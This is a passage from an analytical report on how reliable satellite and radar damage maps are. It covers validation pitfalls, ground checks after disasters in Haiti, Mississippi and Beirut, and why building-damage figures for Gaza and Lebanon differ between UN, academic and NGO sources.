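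Choosing a threshold can also leak test labels into a method, even one that needs no training. Ballinger chose each city's threshold using the same UNOSAT labels that he then scored it on. With 100,000 buildings, chance would barely inflate the scores. But the best threshold depends on how much damage there is, which nobody knows at the start of a war. His precision and recall for Kharkiv therefore show what the method can do when the threshold is chosen using the labels. AUC avoids this problem because it requires no choice of threshold.

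Dietrich and colleagues also set their threshold on the test locations, choosing it to reach the 90 per cent precision they report. Precision could easily be lower in a new region.

Cioppa and colleagues report that in a contest on detecting illegal waste dumps, every entry did acceptably on the test set, but on a separate challenge set none had a better F1 score than random guessing.

### Leaving out a city, or a war

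The remedy is to hold back a whole city, do all training and tuning on the others, and repeat for each city in turn. Ślesiński and colleagues did this with a small model that learned how to combine AlphaEarth and radar scores. It averaged 0.686 when tested within each city but 0.614 on held-back cities, below the fixed mixture's 0.676. The learned model had picked up local detail that was useless elsewhere.

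Dietrich and colleagues trained their method on four areas of Ukraine, tested it on 14 others, and got an AUC of 0.813. On the same test cases, the T-Test scored 0.757, even though Ballinger had calibrated it partly on Chernihiv and Kharkiv, which supply much of the test set. This is good evidence that the method transfers between Ukrainian cities, but it is no evidence about another war, because all 18 areas share a country, an invasion date and a labelling campaign. To test that, a researcher would have to leave all of Ukraine out of the training data.

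Results also depend on the exact software. In the seven cities that Ślesiński and colleagues used, the T-Test package's own benchmark gives an average AUC of 0.78. Their reimplementation scored 0.657 with labels from the same dataset, a drop of 0.12, which is as large as many of the differences between cities. They noticed that their version was conservative but did not find out why. Part of the reason may be that it uses a single satellite track, whereas Ballinger uses passes in both directions.

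A proper test should also report results for each city separately, because the 633,199 buildings come from only twelve cities. If those twelve were a random sample, the usual prediction interval for a thirteenth city's AUC would be about 0.65 to 0.93. The later benchmark added 11 Ukrainian places, with scores from 0.67 to 0.93. These fall within the predicted range, but that range is wide and comes from one war.

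The examples come from only four wars, in Ukraine, Gaza, Syria and Iraq. Ballinger included only cities that UNOSAT had mapped, and he lists Africa, Asia and Latin America as places where the method still needs testing. Matarova and Suleimenova expect their program to struggle with mud-brick houses and informal settlements. A method's score in Mariupol is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work in a town in Darfur.

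### A new war with no labels

Ballinger divided his cities into squares 500 metres wide and compared the average t-value in each with the number of buildings UNOSAT had marked as damaged. The two rose together in all four countries, so a ranking of districts by damage will probably be roughly right in a new war. But they rose at different rates. Among squares with the same number of buildings, one extra point of t went with about 40 per cent more damaged buildings in Ukraine and about twice as many in Gaza. Two extra points would mean about twice as many in Ukraine and four times as many in Gaza. A count of damaged buildings calculated from t-values with another war's formula could therefore be badly wrong.

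The number of damaged buildings can still be estimated as a range. Suppose a program flags 20 per cent of the 50,000 buildings in a newly attacked city, and flagged 3 per cent of them in pre-war images. Its recall in this war is unknown, but suppose it was between 50 and 90 per cent in earlier wars at the same threshold. The correction for imperfect labels, applied with the program's own error rates, gives about 18,100 damaged buildings at the lower recall and 9,800 at the higher. If the fighting raised the false-positive rate to 8 per cent, the bottom of the range would drop to about 7,300. The range is reliable only if the mapmaker fixed the threshold before looking at the war, and local evidence should replace it as soon as somebody can label a few hundred randomly chosen buildings in the city.

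## What was found when inspectors later reached the buildings?

Inspectors who reach a building after a damage map is published can check the map against the building itself instead of another image. Few people have published such checks. Manzini and colleagues knew of only two that compared an automated damage map with inspections, one after a tornado in Mississippi and one after the 2020 port explosion in Beirut. They knew of no such checks on labels that people had made from images, although engineers had made several after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. All of these places were at peace. The evidence from wars is thinner and consists mainly of the ground checks in Yemen and an argument about tanks in Kosovo.

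### Port-au-Prince, 2010

The earthquake of 12 January 2010 left Haiti's capital in such disorder that aid organisations first counted the damage from above. The World Bank's *2010 Haiti Earthquake* describes two counts. In the first, analysts using satellite images with a resolution of 0.5 metres found 5,189 collapsed buildings in Port-au-Prince within 48 hours. In the second, more than 600 volunteer experts in a network called GEO-CAN used aerial photographs with a resolution of 0.15 metres. They marked close to 30,000 buildings in the capital and other towns as destroyed or very heavily damaged. The satellite count was about a quarter of the aerial one, partly because the satellite analysts could not tell one ruined building from the next in the worst areas.

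Over 90 per cent of the volunteers' labels matched other evidence, including reports from the field. But they marked only about half as many buildings as the joint assessment by the UN, the European Commission and the World Bank, whose total was almost 60,000 according to EOmag. GEO-CAN's instructions stressed accuracy, so the volunteers achieved high precision but low recall, leaving out many buildings known to be severely damaged. The figure of half is rough because the joint team had scaled up the aerial counts using field surveys and photographs taken at an angle.

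Booth, Saito and Madabhushi made a more direct check, reported in *The Haiti earthquake of 12 January 2010*. The three engineers went to Port-au-Prince in April and graded 142 buildings in nine places on a European scale of earthquake damage. Grade 4 means very heavy structural damage, such as tilted columns or the collapse of one upper floor. Grade 5 means destruction, which includes the collapse of the ground floor alone. Other people graded the same buildings, before or after the visit, from GEO-CAN's vertical photographs and from oblique ones, which show the walls from four sides.

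| Inspectors' grade | Buildings | Marked 4 or 5 from vertical photographs | Marked 4 or 5 from oblique photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38 | 15 | 25 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 88 | 5 | 7 |

Using the vertical photographs, the readers found 16 of the 54 buildings with grade 4 or 5 damage, a recall of 30 per cent, and 76 per cent of their flags were right. With the oblique photographs, recall rose to 54 per cent and the share of correct flags to 81 per cent. Booth and colleagues reported that 67 per cent of the buildings were identified from the oblique photographs, but they calculated this by dividing the 36 buildings flagged from the air by the 54 found on the ground, and seven of the 36 flags were wrong.

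The most common reason for missing a destroyed building was a soft-storey collapse, in which the ground floor gives way and the floors above drop onto it largely intact. The roof looks undamaged and sits in the same place, one storey lower. The engineers nearly missed one such collapse even from the street. A bomb that breaks the ground-floor columns could presumably cause the same kind of collapse.

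One side street had many of these collapses and more than half of all the heavy damage in the sample, so it dominates the result. The team graded 41 buildings there and gave about 30 of them grade 4 or 5, while GEO-CAN's volunteers had marked six. Booth and colleagues say their sample was small and does not appear representative, so 30 per cent is a poor estimate of recall for the whole city.

Another check after the same earthquake found a lower miss rate. Scher and Van Den Hoek, citing *Damage patterns in Port-au-Prince during the 2010 Haiti earthquake* by Rathje, Bachhuber and colleagues, note that UNOSAT-style labels missed 26.8 per cent of damage in one place where researchers had validated them. This figure is the most relevant to Gaza, where UNOSAT makes the same kind of labels. But the difference between 27 per cent in this check and 70 per cent in the other, in the same city, shows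 how much the miss rate depends on which buildings the inspectors visit and which grades they count as damage.

The inspectors could be wrong too. At one house behind a locked gate, Booth and colleagues saw only a cracked front wall and gave it grade 2. Both sets of aerial readers gave it grade 4, possibly because of debris on the roof at the back. Their grade counts as a false alarm in the table, although they may have been right.

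### A tornado in Mississippi

Robinson, Nsutezo and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid building damage assessment workflow*, tested a program against a much larger set of inspections. A tornado hit Rolling Fork on 24 March 2023, and a satellite photographed the town the next day. The researchers labelled 153 examples in that image, trained a network on them, and on 26 March gave the American Red Cross a damage estimate for each of 1,347 buildings. Red Cross teams then categorised the buildings at 909 addresses. The researchers matched 830 of these addresses to a building outline within 20 metres and dropped the other 79, some of which had been mapped to a point on a road.

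Before the inspectors' results came in, the researchers could check the program only against their own reading of the image. They had labelled 250 randomly chosen buildings by eye, separately from the training examples. The table gives the program's scores against these labels and against the inspectors' results, counting a building as flagged if the program marked any part of it as damaged. Average precision summarises precision over all possible thresholds.

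| Reference data | Precision | Recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from the image | 96% | 74% | 0.96 |
| Inspections, "major damage" or "destroyed" | 86% | 80% | 0.81 |
| Inspections, "destroyed" only | 84% | 90% | 0.86 |

Scoring the flags against labels made from the image made them look more reliable than they were, probably in part because the program and the labellers had looked at the same picture. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of damage. The lower two rows count the inspectors' "minor damage" as undamaged, so a flag on a house with a few missing tiles is a false alarm there, though the labellers may well have called that house damaged.

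The last two rows can also be used to work out how the program did on buildings that were badly damaged but not destroyed. Of every 100 buildings it flagged, about 86 had major damage or worse, of which 84 were destroyed and 2 had major damage. Dividing by recall gives the number the inspectors found, which is about 108 buildings with major damage or worse (86.2 / 0.801) and about 93 destroyed (84 / 0.90). Subtracting the unrounded totals leaves about 14 buildings with major damage, and the program found 2 of them, roughly 15 per cent. Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 12 to 19 per cent. The recall for both groups together is much higher, at 80 per cent, because most of the badly hit buildings in Rolling Fork were destroyed.

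### Beirut, 2020

After the Beirut port explosion of 4 August 2020, engineers inspected 172 buildings and sorted them into six classes, from no damage to full collapse. Manzini and colleagues describe how other researchers compared these classes with a radar map from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the California Institute of Technology. The map gave each pixel, about 10 by 10 metres, a value between 0 and 1. These values correlated with the inspectors' classes, which supports using the map to rank streets by damage. But a correlation doesn't measure precision or recall, and Manzini and colleagues found it unclear how the researchers got a value for each building from the pixels.

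Racek and colleagues report 86 per cent precision for their radar program in Beirut, but this figure rests on much less inspection than it might seem to. Their damaged cases are harbour buildings that the explosion destroyed completely, which analysts at the German Aerospace Center had identified from sharp satellite images and field reports. Each test mixed about 22 of these buildings with nearly 2,200 undamaged cases from dates other than the explosion. The program found 21 of the 22 and raised about three false alarms on average, so about 86 per cent of its flags were correct.

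The score leaves out about 340 other buildings that the program flagged across the city in the period of the explosion, and nobody in this test visited them to check for damage. Recall was measured on 22 buildings, so finding or missing one changes it by 4.5 points. Racek and colleagues think the harbour's large buildings were particularly easy to classify. In the centre of Mariupol, the cut-off from Beirut gave a recall of 43 per cent against UN labels, which nobody had validated in the field.

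### Houses in Lake Charles

Hurricane Laura struck near Lake Charles, Louisiana, on 27 August 2020, when the pandemic restricted how assessors could view properties. Agencies considered drone images a satisfactory substitute for visiting each house. According to Manzini and colleagues' summary, the National Academies' *Compounding Disasters in Gulf Coast Communities 2020-2021* (2024) found that people misread the images and that repairable houses were demolished as a result, at great cost to their owners and the agencies. The agencies then refused to use virtual inspections in future disasters.

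In Haiti the main error was missing damage, whereas in Lake Charles people saw too much of it. The Lake Charles images were also sharper than any satellite's, and people, not software, had labelled them. The errors were so harmful because the agencies acted on the labels house by house. A damage map with a precision of 86 per cent may be good enough for deciding how many tents to send to a town, but if agencies used it to choose which buildings to demolish, 14 of every 100 demolitions would be irreversible mistakes. Agencies clearing ruins in Gaza or Mariupol may face the same choice, and an inspector should see each building before they demolish it.

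### Tanks in Kosovo

The best-known dispute over a ground survey of war damage concerns vehicles. When NATO's air war against Yugoslavia ended in June 1999, US commanders said it had destroyed about 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and up to 450 guns and mortars in Kosovo. After a NATO team searched the province for the remains, the alliance lowered the figures in September to 93 tanks, 153 carriers and 389 guns and mortars.

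In May 2000 Newsweek reported on an unpublished US Air Force study with far lower numbers. The investigators had found 14 destroyed tanks, 18 carriers and 20 artillery pieces, and had confirmed only 58 of the 744 strikes that pilots had reported as successful. Newsweek concluded that pilots had greatly exaggerated their success and that commanders had suppressed the result. NATO and the Pentagon replied that the team had counted only the wrecks still there when it arrived. Yugoslav forces had been given time to tow damaged vehicles away, so the September count also drew on cockpit video, satellite images and interviews with aircrew.

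The wrecks give a minimum count of what was destroyed. NATO's September figure is an estimate that also relies on other evidence. The wrecks cannot show how far to trust that evidence, because an empty field could mean either that the shot missed or that the crew recovered the tank. Yugoslav forces had also put out dummy tanks, which a pilot several kilometres up could mistake for real ones.

Buildings are easier to check than vehicles because they can't be moved. But if inspectors arrive late, the evidence may have changed, as it had in Kosovo. A bulldozer may have cleared the ruin, or an army may have demolished a house that had only a hole in its roof when the satellite passed. In the second case, the empty plot would make a label of "destroyed" look correct even though it was wrong when the image was taken.

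### Which damage maps get right

In every comparison, the readers or programs did best on buildings that had visibly broken apart. The program in Rolling Fork found 90 per cent of destroyed buildings but only about 15 per cent of those with major damage. In Port-au-Prince, readers of vertical photographs recognised 15 of 38 destroyed buildings and 1 of 16 with grade 4 damage. The drone and satellite labels of hurricane damage, which nobody checked on the ground, also agree with each other far better on destroyed buildings than on lighter damage.

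Haiti shows that high recall for "destroyed" holds only where the weapon or storm tears buildings open, because an engineer may call a building destroyed when its roof is unbroken. The first UN map of Port-au-Prince allowed for such cases. *UN Releases Map Showing Damage in Haiti* (Post, 2010) reported that sites marked "No Visual Damage" might still have major structural damage.

In Haiti and Mississippi, between 76 and over 90 per cent of flags for heavy damage were correct. Both places were hard hit, and this share falls where damage is rare.

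The places inspectors reach are seldom typical. In Haiti, the team working for the World Bank chose survey areas partly because they had many destroyed buildings, and Booth and colleagues avoided the shanty towns for security reasons. Shanty towns held more than a quarter of the buildings in the wider sample that readers graded from oblique photographs. The joint assessment needed different correction factors for different kinds of neighbourhood, so recall measured in middle-class streets is a poor guide to recall in a shanty town.

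Selection bias may be worse in a war. Mines, front lines and permits determine which districts inspectors can enter first, and all three are related to how the fighting damaged a place. A town that changed hands quickly may be accessible within weeks, while one that an army levelled and still occupies stays closed. Inspectors who can reach only the first kind of town should publish separate error rates for shelled, bombed and bulldozed areas, and leave the rate for bulldozed areas blank if they have seen none.

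### Recording claims so that someone can score them later

Inspectors may eventually reach Gaza in large numbers. *Assessment of physical damage caused to buildings by the war on Gaza* (2024), from ESCWA, the UN's commission for Western Asia, reports that the Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics plans to list the buildings after the war. That list could be used to check every damage map of Gaza made since 2023, but only if the mapmakers have kept a record of their original claims.

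Damage maps are sometimes revised after publication. UNOSAT's first six surveys of Gaza had no "possibly damaged" class. When UNOSAT introduced it in April 2024, the number of buildings labelled as damaged rose by 39 per cent from the previous survey, and UNOSAT later added the class to the earlier surveys, as Scher and Van Den Hoek describe. In the revised data for 29 February 2024, about 27,500 of some 124,000 points belong to this class. A researcher who downloads that survey today to check its accuracy will be checking different data from what UNOSAT gave aid agencies in March 2024.

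UNOSAT's rule for estimating damaged homes also changed. According to ESCWA, in spring 2024 UNOSAT counted 80 per cent of homes in severely damaged buildings and 20 per cent in moderately damaged ones. By October 2025 the shares had risen to 100 and 50 per cent. A thousand homes in moderately damaged buildings would count as 200 damaged homes under the earlier rule and 500 under the later one, with no change on the ground. Both revisions may be improvements, but each needs its own version number and date, and the old file has to stay available.

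One UNOSAT map of Port-au-Prince, Haiti (UNOSAT, 2010), is marked "Version 2.0" and shows its time of publication to the minute. Another UN map lists the dates and resolution of its images and includes a promise of validation in the field. The image date matters more than the publication date, because an inspector can use it to work out which damage the analysts could have seen.

To be scored, a file must also list every building assessed, with its outline, including those judged undamaged and those hidden by cloud. UNOSAT's published points lack such a list. Microsoft's damage tool, HASTE, comes close. Robinson and colleagues describe one response in which it produced a file with a damage value for each building outline and an entry for cloud or unknown. They release their damage layers through the Humanitarian Data Exchange, an open website for aid data.

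The file should also state the threshold, because precision and recall depend heavily on it. For Racek and colleagues' program in Mariupol, the threshold carried over from Beirut gave 80 per cent precision and 43 per cent recall, while the threshold that scored best on the Mariupol labels gave 69 per cent and 62 per cent. If the file also keeps each building's raw score, later researchers can try other thresholds without altering the original claim.

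Publishing the file may be dangerous if it shows which buildings in a ruined district are still habitable. In that case, a mapmaker can keep the file private and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single label would change the code, so anyone who receives the file years later can confirm that nobody has edited it. The hash needs a date from an outside party, such as a public archive.

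The inspection plan can also be ready in advance, with a random sample drawn from the frozen list so that inspectors don't just visit the ruins nearest the road. They should work blind, look at the back and inside of each building where they can, and ask residents when the damage happened.

Inspectors need not all be engineers. *Lessons for Remote Post-earthquake Reconnaissance from the 14 August 2021 Haiti Earthquake* reports that local people without specialist training recorded the damage to over 2,000 buildings and engineers assessed it remotely. Residents of a closed war zone could start recording a sample of buildings in the same way before any foreign inspector arrives, wherever they can safely take photographs.

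## Why do UN, academic and NGO figures for the same war differ?

At least four figures exist for the number of damaged buildings in Gaza in autumn 2024, ranging from 163,778 to more than 214,000. All four appear in Scher and Van Den Hoek's study, which compares their radar program with UNOSAT's labels.

| Damaged buildings | Source | Damage up to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 163,778 | UNOSAT's analysts | 3–6 September 2024 | About two thirds of UNOSAT's structures |
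| 175,691 | Radar program | 5 September 2024 | 53% of the volunteers' outlines |
| 191,263 | Radar program | 31 October 2024 | 57.9% of the volunteers' outlines, or 67.8% of those the program can monitor |
| Over 214,000 | Both lists merged | September for UNOSAT, October for radar | 64% |

### From 163,778 to 214,000

The first two figures cover almost the same period, so the gap of about 12,000 does not come from the dates. One likely cause is that the counts use different building lists. The radar count uses the volunteers' map, which has 330,079 outlines, while UNOSAT's percentages imply a list of only 240,000 to 247,000 structures. The volunteers may have drawn several outlines where UNOSAT has one structure, or included sheds that UNOSAT left out. If the extra outlines were spread evenly over Gaza, the 175,691 flagged outlines would correspond to only about 131,000 of UNOSAT's structures,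 and the radar count would be lower than UNOSAT's. UNOSAT does not publish its outlines, so nobody else can check this.

The gap of 12,000 is also the net result of much larger disagreements. By early September the program had flagged about 79 per cent of UNOSAT's points and missed about 34,000. Its total was still higher, so it must have flagged roughly 46,000 outlines without a UNOSAT point, assuming one outline per point. Some of these are probably buildings with damaged walls, while others may be intact houses beside a ruin or second outlines of a building that UNOSAT counted once.

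The figure rose from 175,691 to 191,263 mostly because the program had eight more weeks of images. It found about 280 newly damaged buildings a day in those weeks, compared with 2,300 a day in the first six weeks of the war.

The two percentages for the 191,263 buildings differ only because one denominator includes buildings that the program cannot monitor and the other does not. UNOSAT had a lower count than the radar program but a percentage higher than 57.9 because it used a different building list.

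Scher and Van Den Hoek produced the last figure by merging the two lists and counting each building once. The lists have about 355,000 entries between them, so a merged total of 214,000 means that about 141,000 buildings are on both lists and 73,000, about a third of the total, are on only one. Merging recovers damage that one source missed, such as farmhouses that radar cannot monitor, but it also keeps the false alarms from both. The merged figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many buildings at least one source lists as damaged, but the true number of damaged buildings may be higher or lower. The published share of 64 per cent implies a total of about 334,000 buildings instead of 330,079, perhaps because some UNOSAT points have no outline on the volunteers' map.

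Figures also depend on the thresholds each team chooses. Scher told Undark in 2024 that their numbers were a minimum because they counted a building only if flagged pixels covered almost all of it. The World Bank's *Damage to Buildings and Infrastructure*, an early radar analysis of Gaza, used two thresholds, flagging a pixel if its coherence fell either 3 or 2.5 standard deviations below the pre-war average. If ordinary variation follows a normal distribution, the looser rule wrongly flags about 0.6 per cent of undisturbed pixels, more than four times the stricter rule's rate of about 0.13 per cent. The team also used two building lists and labelled its results preliminary and unverified.

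### A class that added a quarter to the count

UNOSAT's count jumped 39 per cent in April 2024, when it added a "possibly damaged" class. In the data that Scher and Van Den Hoek used, the three classes based on visible damage rose from 96,365 points in February to 100,737 in April, an increase of less than 5 per cent. The new class added another 27,815 points. Almost all of the 39 per cent therefore came from the change in definition, and a newspaper that compared the two releases would have wrongly reported a surge in destruction.

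The class also makes UNOSAT's count look closer to the radar program's than it is. It accounts for about 41,000 of UNOSAT's September 2024 points. Without them, the gap grows from about 12,000 to about 50,000.

The number of "possibly damaged" structures was probably also revised after publication. When UNOSAT announced its July 2024 survey, Arab News reported 151,265 structures, of which 20 per cent, or about 30,000, were only possibly damaged. In Scher and Van Den Hoek's data, the same survey has 40,569 points in that class, while the counts in the other classes are nearly unchanged.

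### From buildings to homes

Aid agencies plan for families, so they need a count of homes. Under UNOSAT's weights, a block of ten flats adds ten damaged homes if an analyst marks it as severely damaged, but only two if it is just near a crater. The total is best read as an equivalent number of damaged homes, because no list of the individual homes exists.

UNOSAT estimated 320,622 damaged homes in Gaza for October 2025. The final damage assessment by the World Bank, the UN and the EU covers the same two years but gives a higher figure of 371,888 homes destroyed or damaged, according to a UN (2026) press release. SBS reports that this is 76.6 per cent of all homes there.

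The 51,000 extra homes may simply be the ones that UNOSAT's weights remove. UNOSAT's July 2025 map has the numbers needed to test this.

| Class | Structures | Weight | Weighted structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 102,067 | 100% | 102,067 |
| Severely damaged | 17,421 | 100% | 17,421 |
| Moderately damaged | 41,895 | 50% | 20,948 |
| Possibly damaged | 31,429 | 20% | 6,286 |
| Total | 192,812 | | 146,721 |

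UNOSAT estimated 282,904 damaged homes in July, or 1.93 per weighted structure. If buildings in every class have about the same number of homes, the 192,812 marked structures contained about 372,000 homes. That is almost exactly the joint assessment's figure, but the match is partly luck because the joint assessment extends three months later. The same calculation for October gives 355,000 to 414,000, depending on how the remaining structures divide between severe and moderate damage. The joint assessment also used data verified on the ground, so weighting may not be the only reason the two estimates differ.

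### The latest figures for Gaza

In the newest UN count, 201,290 buildings in Gaza, or 82 per cent of the total, had been damaged by 16 June 2026. Of these, 134,422 were destroyed and 13,848 severely damaged. The count also includes about 328,600 damaged homes. Altawell's *82% of Gaza buildings damaged in Israeli genocide, Palestinian statistics agency says* (2026) attributes these numbers to the Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics. But the bureau based its statement on UNOSAT's analysis, according to Anadolu's *İsrail soykırımında binaların yüzde 82'sinin zarar gördüğü Gazze'de Filistinliler barınma mücadelesi veriyor* (2026). When UNRWA told UN News in August that about 200,000 buildings were damaged, it was citing much the same assessment. The agreement between these reports does not confirm the count, because they all repeat it.

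Official documents can also contain old figures. OCHA's *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot 22 July 2026* gives 81 per cent, based on UNOSAT's images of 11 October 2025, although the number of destroyed buildings had risen by about 11,000 since then.

The 82 per cent figure depends heavily on UNOSAT's building list. The same 201,290 buildings would be 61 per cent of the volunteers' outlines, 92 per cent of the 217,761 permanent buildings on the Israeli military's list, and about 73 per cent of a fourth list, which AIOCP, an Arab reconstruction organisation, drew from aerial images with a resolution of 10 centimetres. These alternative percentages are not proper estimates, because the lists define a building differently, but they show how much the choice of list can change the headline percentage.

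AIOCP may soon add a count based partly on ground inspections. Since January 2026 it has sent engineers to inspect homes in Gaza, although its figures for Rafah, in the south, still come from aerial images. Its "minor" class covers broken doors and windows, which satellite images don't show, and its "severe" class requires damage to columns, beams or other load-bearing parts. The inspectors could therefore find more damaged buildings than UNOSAT in the areas they reach and also disagree with it about which are severely damaged.

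The joint assessment estimates physical damage at $35.2 billion, including $18.0 billion for housing, according to the UN (2026) summary. The headline figure in much of the press, $71.4 billion, is the estimated cost of recovery and reconstruction, which also covers needs other than repairing physical damage, such as emergency food aid.

The main academic figure is older. *The destruction of Gaza* (Rinaldo, Alazzeh and colleagues, 2026) found damage to 67.9 per cent of Gaza's built-up area by 31 October 2024. This is a share of area, not of buildings. The paper's abstract calls the area "destroyed", although the radar method cannot tell destroyed buildings from damaged ones. Scher and Van Den Hoek co-wrote the paper and supplied its radar data, so the result does not independently confirm their own figure of 67.8 per cent of monitored buildings.

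The paper also reports that 82 per cent of Gaza was damaged at least once, which matches UNOSAT's figure only by coincidence. Rinaldo and colleagues divided Gaza into 441 one-square-kilometre squares and counted a square as damaged once the radar found any damage in it. One flagged pixel, which covers 0.16 per cent of a square, would be enough.

### Lebanon, 2026

Israel and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah went back to war in March 2026. In June, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and Lebanon's National Council for Scientific Research (CNRS) published a count of damaged and destroyed buildings in southern Lebanon. According to UNDP's *Rapid damage assessment estimates over USD 1.38 Billion in building damage* (2026), an AI model compared high-resolution satellite images from 23 October 2025 and 29 April 2026, and UNDP staff then reviewed the results building by building. They found 11,095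 buildings destroyed, 2,242 partially damaged and 9,311 with minor damage.

Other damage counts for the same war look very different. Dezeen's *Conflict Ecology uses synthetic aperture radar to analyse building damage in Lebanon* gives a count by Scher and Van Den Hoek's laboratory and another by the BBC. AFP's *More than 62,000 Lebanon housing units damaged, destroyed in Israel war* (2026) and Lighthouse Reports' *Making Southern Lebanon Unlivable* give two more, both by the CNRS.

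| Counted by | Area | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict Ecology (radar) | All Lebanon | 28 February to 4 April | 2,154 buildings damaged |
| BBC | All Lebanon | 2 March to mid-April | Over 1,400 buildings destroyed |
| CNRS | All Lebanon | First 45 days or so | 21,700 homes destroyed, 40,500 damaged |
| UNDP and CNRS | The south | 23 October 2025 to 29 April | 11,095 buildings destroyed, 11,553 damaged |
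| CNRS, later | The south | Summer 2026 | Almost 85,000 homes destroyed or damaged |

The figures differ partly because they cover different dates. A ceasefire took effect in mid-April, but Lighthouse Reports found that 65 per cent of the signs of destruction in the occupied south date from after 16 April, when Israeli forces controlled emptied villages. UNDP's images cover only the first two weeks after that date, and the radar count ends before it. In mid-May the head of the CNRS reported 5,386 homes destroyed and 5,246 damaged since the truce, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanon Says Over 10,000 Homes Destroyed or Damaged Since Israel Truce* (2026).

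Different dates don't fully explain the gap, because the CNRS had already counted 21,700 destroyed homes before the truce. At UNDP's ratio of 1.6 homes per destroyed building, that is about 13,500 buildings, more than six times the radar count of all damaged buildings. The radar program was probably set to be very strict. It monitored 2,489,231 buildings and detected damage to 2,154, so its false-positive rate was below 0.09 per cent even if every detection was wrong. The 1.2 per cent rate from Gaza would have produced about 30,000 false alarms. A program that strict will miss a lot of damage, particularly in villages among orchards, where coherence is low. The BBC counted only destruction it had verified and said that the true scale was probably much higher. The radar and BBC figures are best treated as minimums.

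The CNRS and UNDP also measured different areas with different evidence. The CNRS combines satellite images and AI with reports from the public and field checks, according to The New Arab's *Israel destroys over 1,000 homes a day in Lebanon, report finds* (2026). UNDP's count for the south uses only images, and Harici's *UNDP estimates $1.38 billion in building damage across southern Lebanon* (2026) reports that the study fully analysed only 4 of 52 areas in Nabatieh and none of 77 in Sidon. Even the CNRS's later figure leaves out the 20 to 30 per cent of buildings it had not yet assessed.

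UNDP gives its AI model an overall accuracy of about 85 per cent. Staff produced that figure by looking at images, so it measures agreement between the model and human readers. For Beirut and Mount Lebanon, UNDP also compared the results with records from the Lebanese army and UN security staff, then checked them on the ground with the CNRS. It found 146 buildings destroyed and 264 partially damaged, according to L'Orient Today's *Key takeaways from the UN study on Israeli destruction in Beirut* (2026). The Beirut figures are therefore better supported than the 85 per cent figure. The field checks could be used to estimate the model's error rates, though rates from dense city blocks would be an imperfect guide to those in villages.

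Counting damaged homes is as difficult in Lebanon as in Gaza. UNDP reports 41,392 homes in damaged buildings in the south. Harici says the estimate for destroyed buildings assumes an average flat of 150 square metres, whereas Gaza's figures start from a census. UNDP also counts every home in a damaged building. If it used UNOSAT's weights, treating "partial" as moderate damage and "minor" as possible damage, its total would fall from about 41,000 to about 24,000.

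Press reports add further confusion:

- On 22 April AFP quoted the head of the CNRS as saying that the war had destroyed 21,700 homes and damaged 40,500. Arab News' *More than 50,000 Lebanon housing units damaged, destroyed in Israel war*, another version of the same AFP story, has him saying 17,756 and 32,668. Later reports use the higher total.
- Arab News' *Lebanese accuse Israel of wiping their towns off the map* (2026) says that Israeli attacks have "destroyed" more than 290,000 homes since 2023, 61,000 of them in the latest war. These totals include damaged homes, and more than three quarters of them date from before March 2026.
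- L'Orient Today's *Israel has completely destroyed more than 11,000 buildings in southern Lebanon* (2026) dates the 11,095 destroyed buildings from 2 March. UNDP's earlier image is from October 2025, so the total includes anything destroyed in the four months before the war resumed.

### When a government rejects the figures

In mid-2024 the Israeli military disputed the UN's figures for Gaza, saying that 16 per cent of buildings were destroyed, while the UN's headline figure was 55 per cent. Israel National News shows that the two sides had counted almost the same number of destroyed structures. The military's 16 per cent was about 36,000 permanent structures damaged beyond repair. UNOSAT's survey of 3 May found 36,935 destroyed structures, and its 55 per cent also included some 105,000 with lighter or possible damage. The similar totals do not prove that both sides marked the same buildings,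 but the dispute was over where to draw the line between damaged and destroyed.

The military had a fair complaint about how others used the UN figure. UNRWA had claimed that more than half of Gaza's buildings were completely destroyed, and wrongly cited UNOSAT. Two years later, WAFA's *PCBS says Israel destroyed 82% of all buildings in Gaza* (2026) repeated the mistake in its headline by counting damaged buildings as destroyed. By then about 55 per cent of structures were destroyed, so UNRWA's claim, false in 2024, had become true.

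In Myanmar the dispute was mainly over who had burned the buildings. In August 2017 the army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Rakhine State, and kept independent investigators out. Officials blamed the fires on militants and on the residents themselves. By that December, Human Rights Watch had identified 354 partly or wholly destroyed villages in satellite images. In 2018 a UN fact-finding mission raised the count to at least 392 villages and 37,700 structures. In 2020 a commission appointed by Myanmar's own government concluded that members of the security forces had probably killed villagers and destroyed homes. The images showed where and when the villages burned, but investigators needed witnesses to establish who had set the fires.

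The Myanmar case also shows why dated images matter. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch reported that the authorities had bulldozed at least 55 of the villages, including some that had not burned. An inspector who arrived after the bulldozing would have found bare ground at these sites, whether or not they had burned.

After soldiers fought the Islamist group Boko Haram in the Nigerian town of Baga in April 2013, Human Rights Watch compared satellite images and counted 2,275 destroyed buildings and 125 severely damaged ones. The army denied destruction on that scale. Anyone with the same images can recount the buildings but can't check a denial that doesn't list them.

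### Objections to the count and objections about context

Critics can fairly object to the Gaza maps' "possibly damaged" class, choice of building list and weighted figure for homes. Someone who accepts all of these objections can still use the destroyed class alone, which covers about 55 per cent of Gaza's structures.

Other critics accept that the destruction happened but object to the conclusions people draw from it. New images of Gaza on Google's maps spread online in September 2026. Levy (2026) then wrote in *Satellite Images of Gaza Don’t Explain the War on Terrorism*, published by the pro-Israel media-monitoring group HonestReporting, that the images show neither Hamas's tunnels nor the military purpose of a strike. She says that Hamas used tall buildings to track troops and rigged houses with explosives, and she criticises news outlets for treating the images as proof of genocide.

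Levy is right that a photograph from above cannot show what was under a building, who was using it or why an army destroyed it, and changing the count would not answer those questions. But claims that a building was a military target also need evidence from elsewhere. The dispute over demolitions in southern Lebanon has little to do with counting. Israel has published videos of them and says that it is destroying Hezbollah's infrastructure, according to Michigan Public's *Mirroring Gaza, Israel is destroying towns and villages in southern Lebanon* (2026), while UN-appointed experts condemn the destruction of housing there.

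Dated images can still narrow the possible explanations. If a village was standing when an army took control of it and was rubble a month later, fighting over the village is a less likely cause. But the images cannot show whether there was a weapons store under the houses.

### What both sides need to publish

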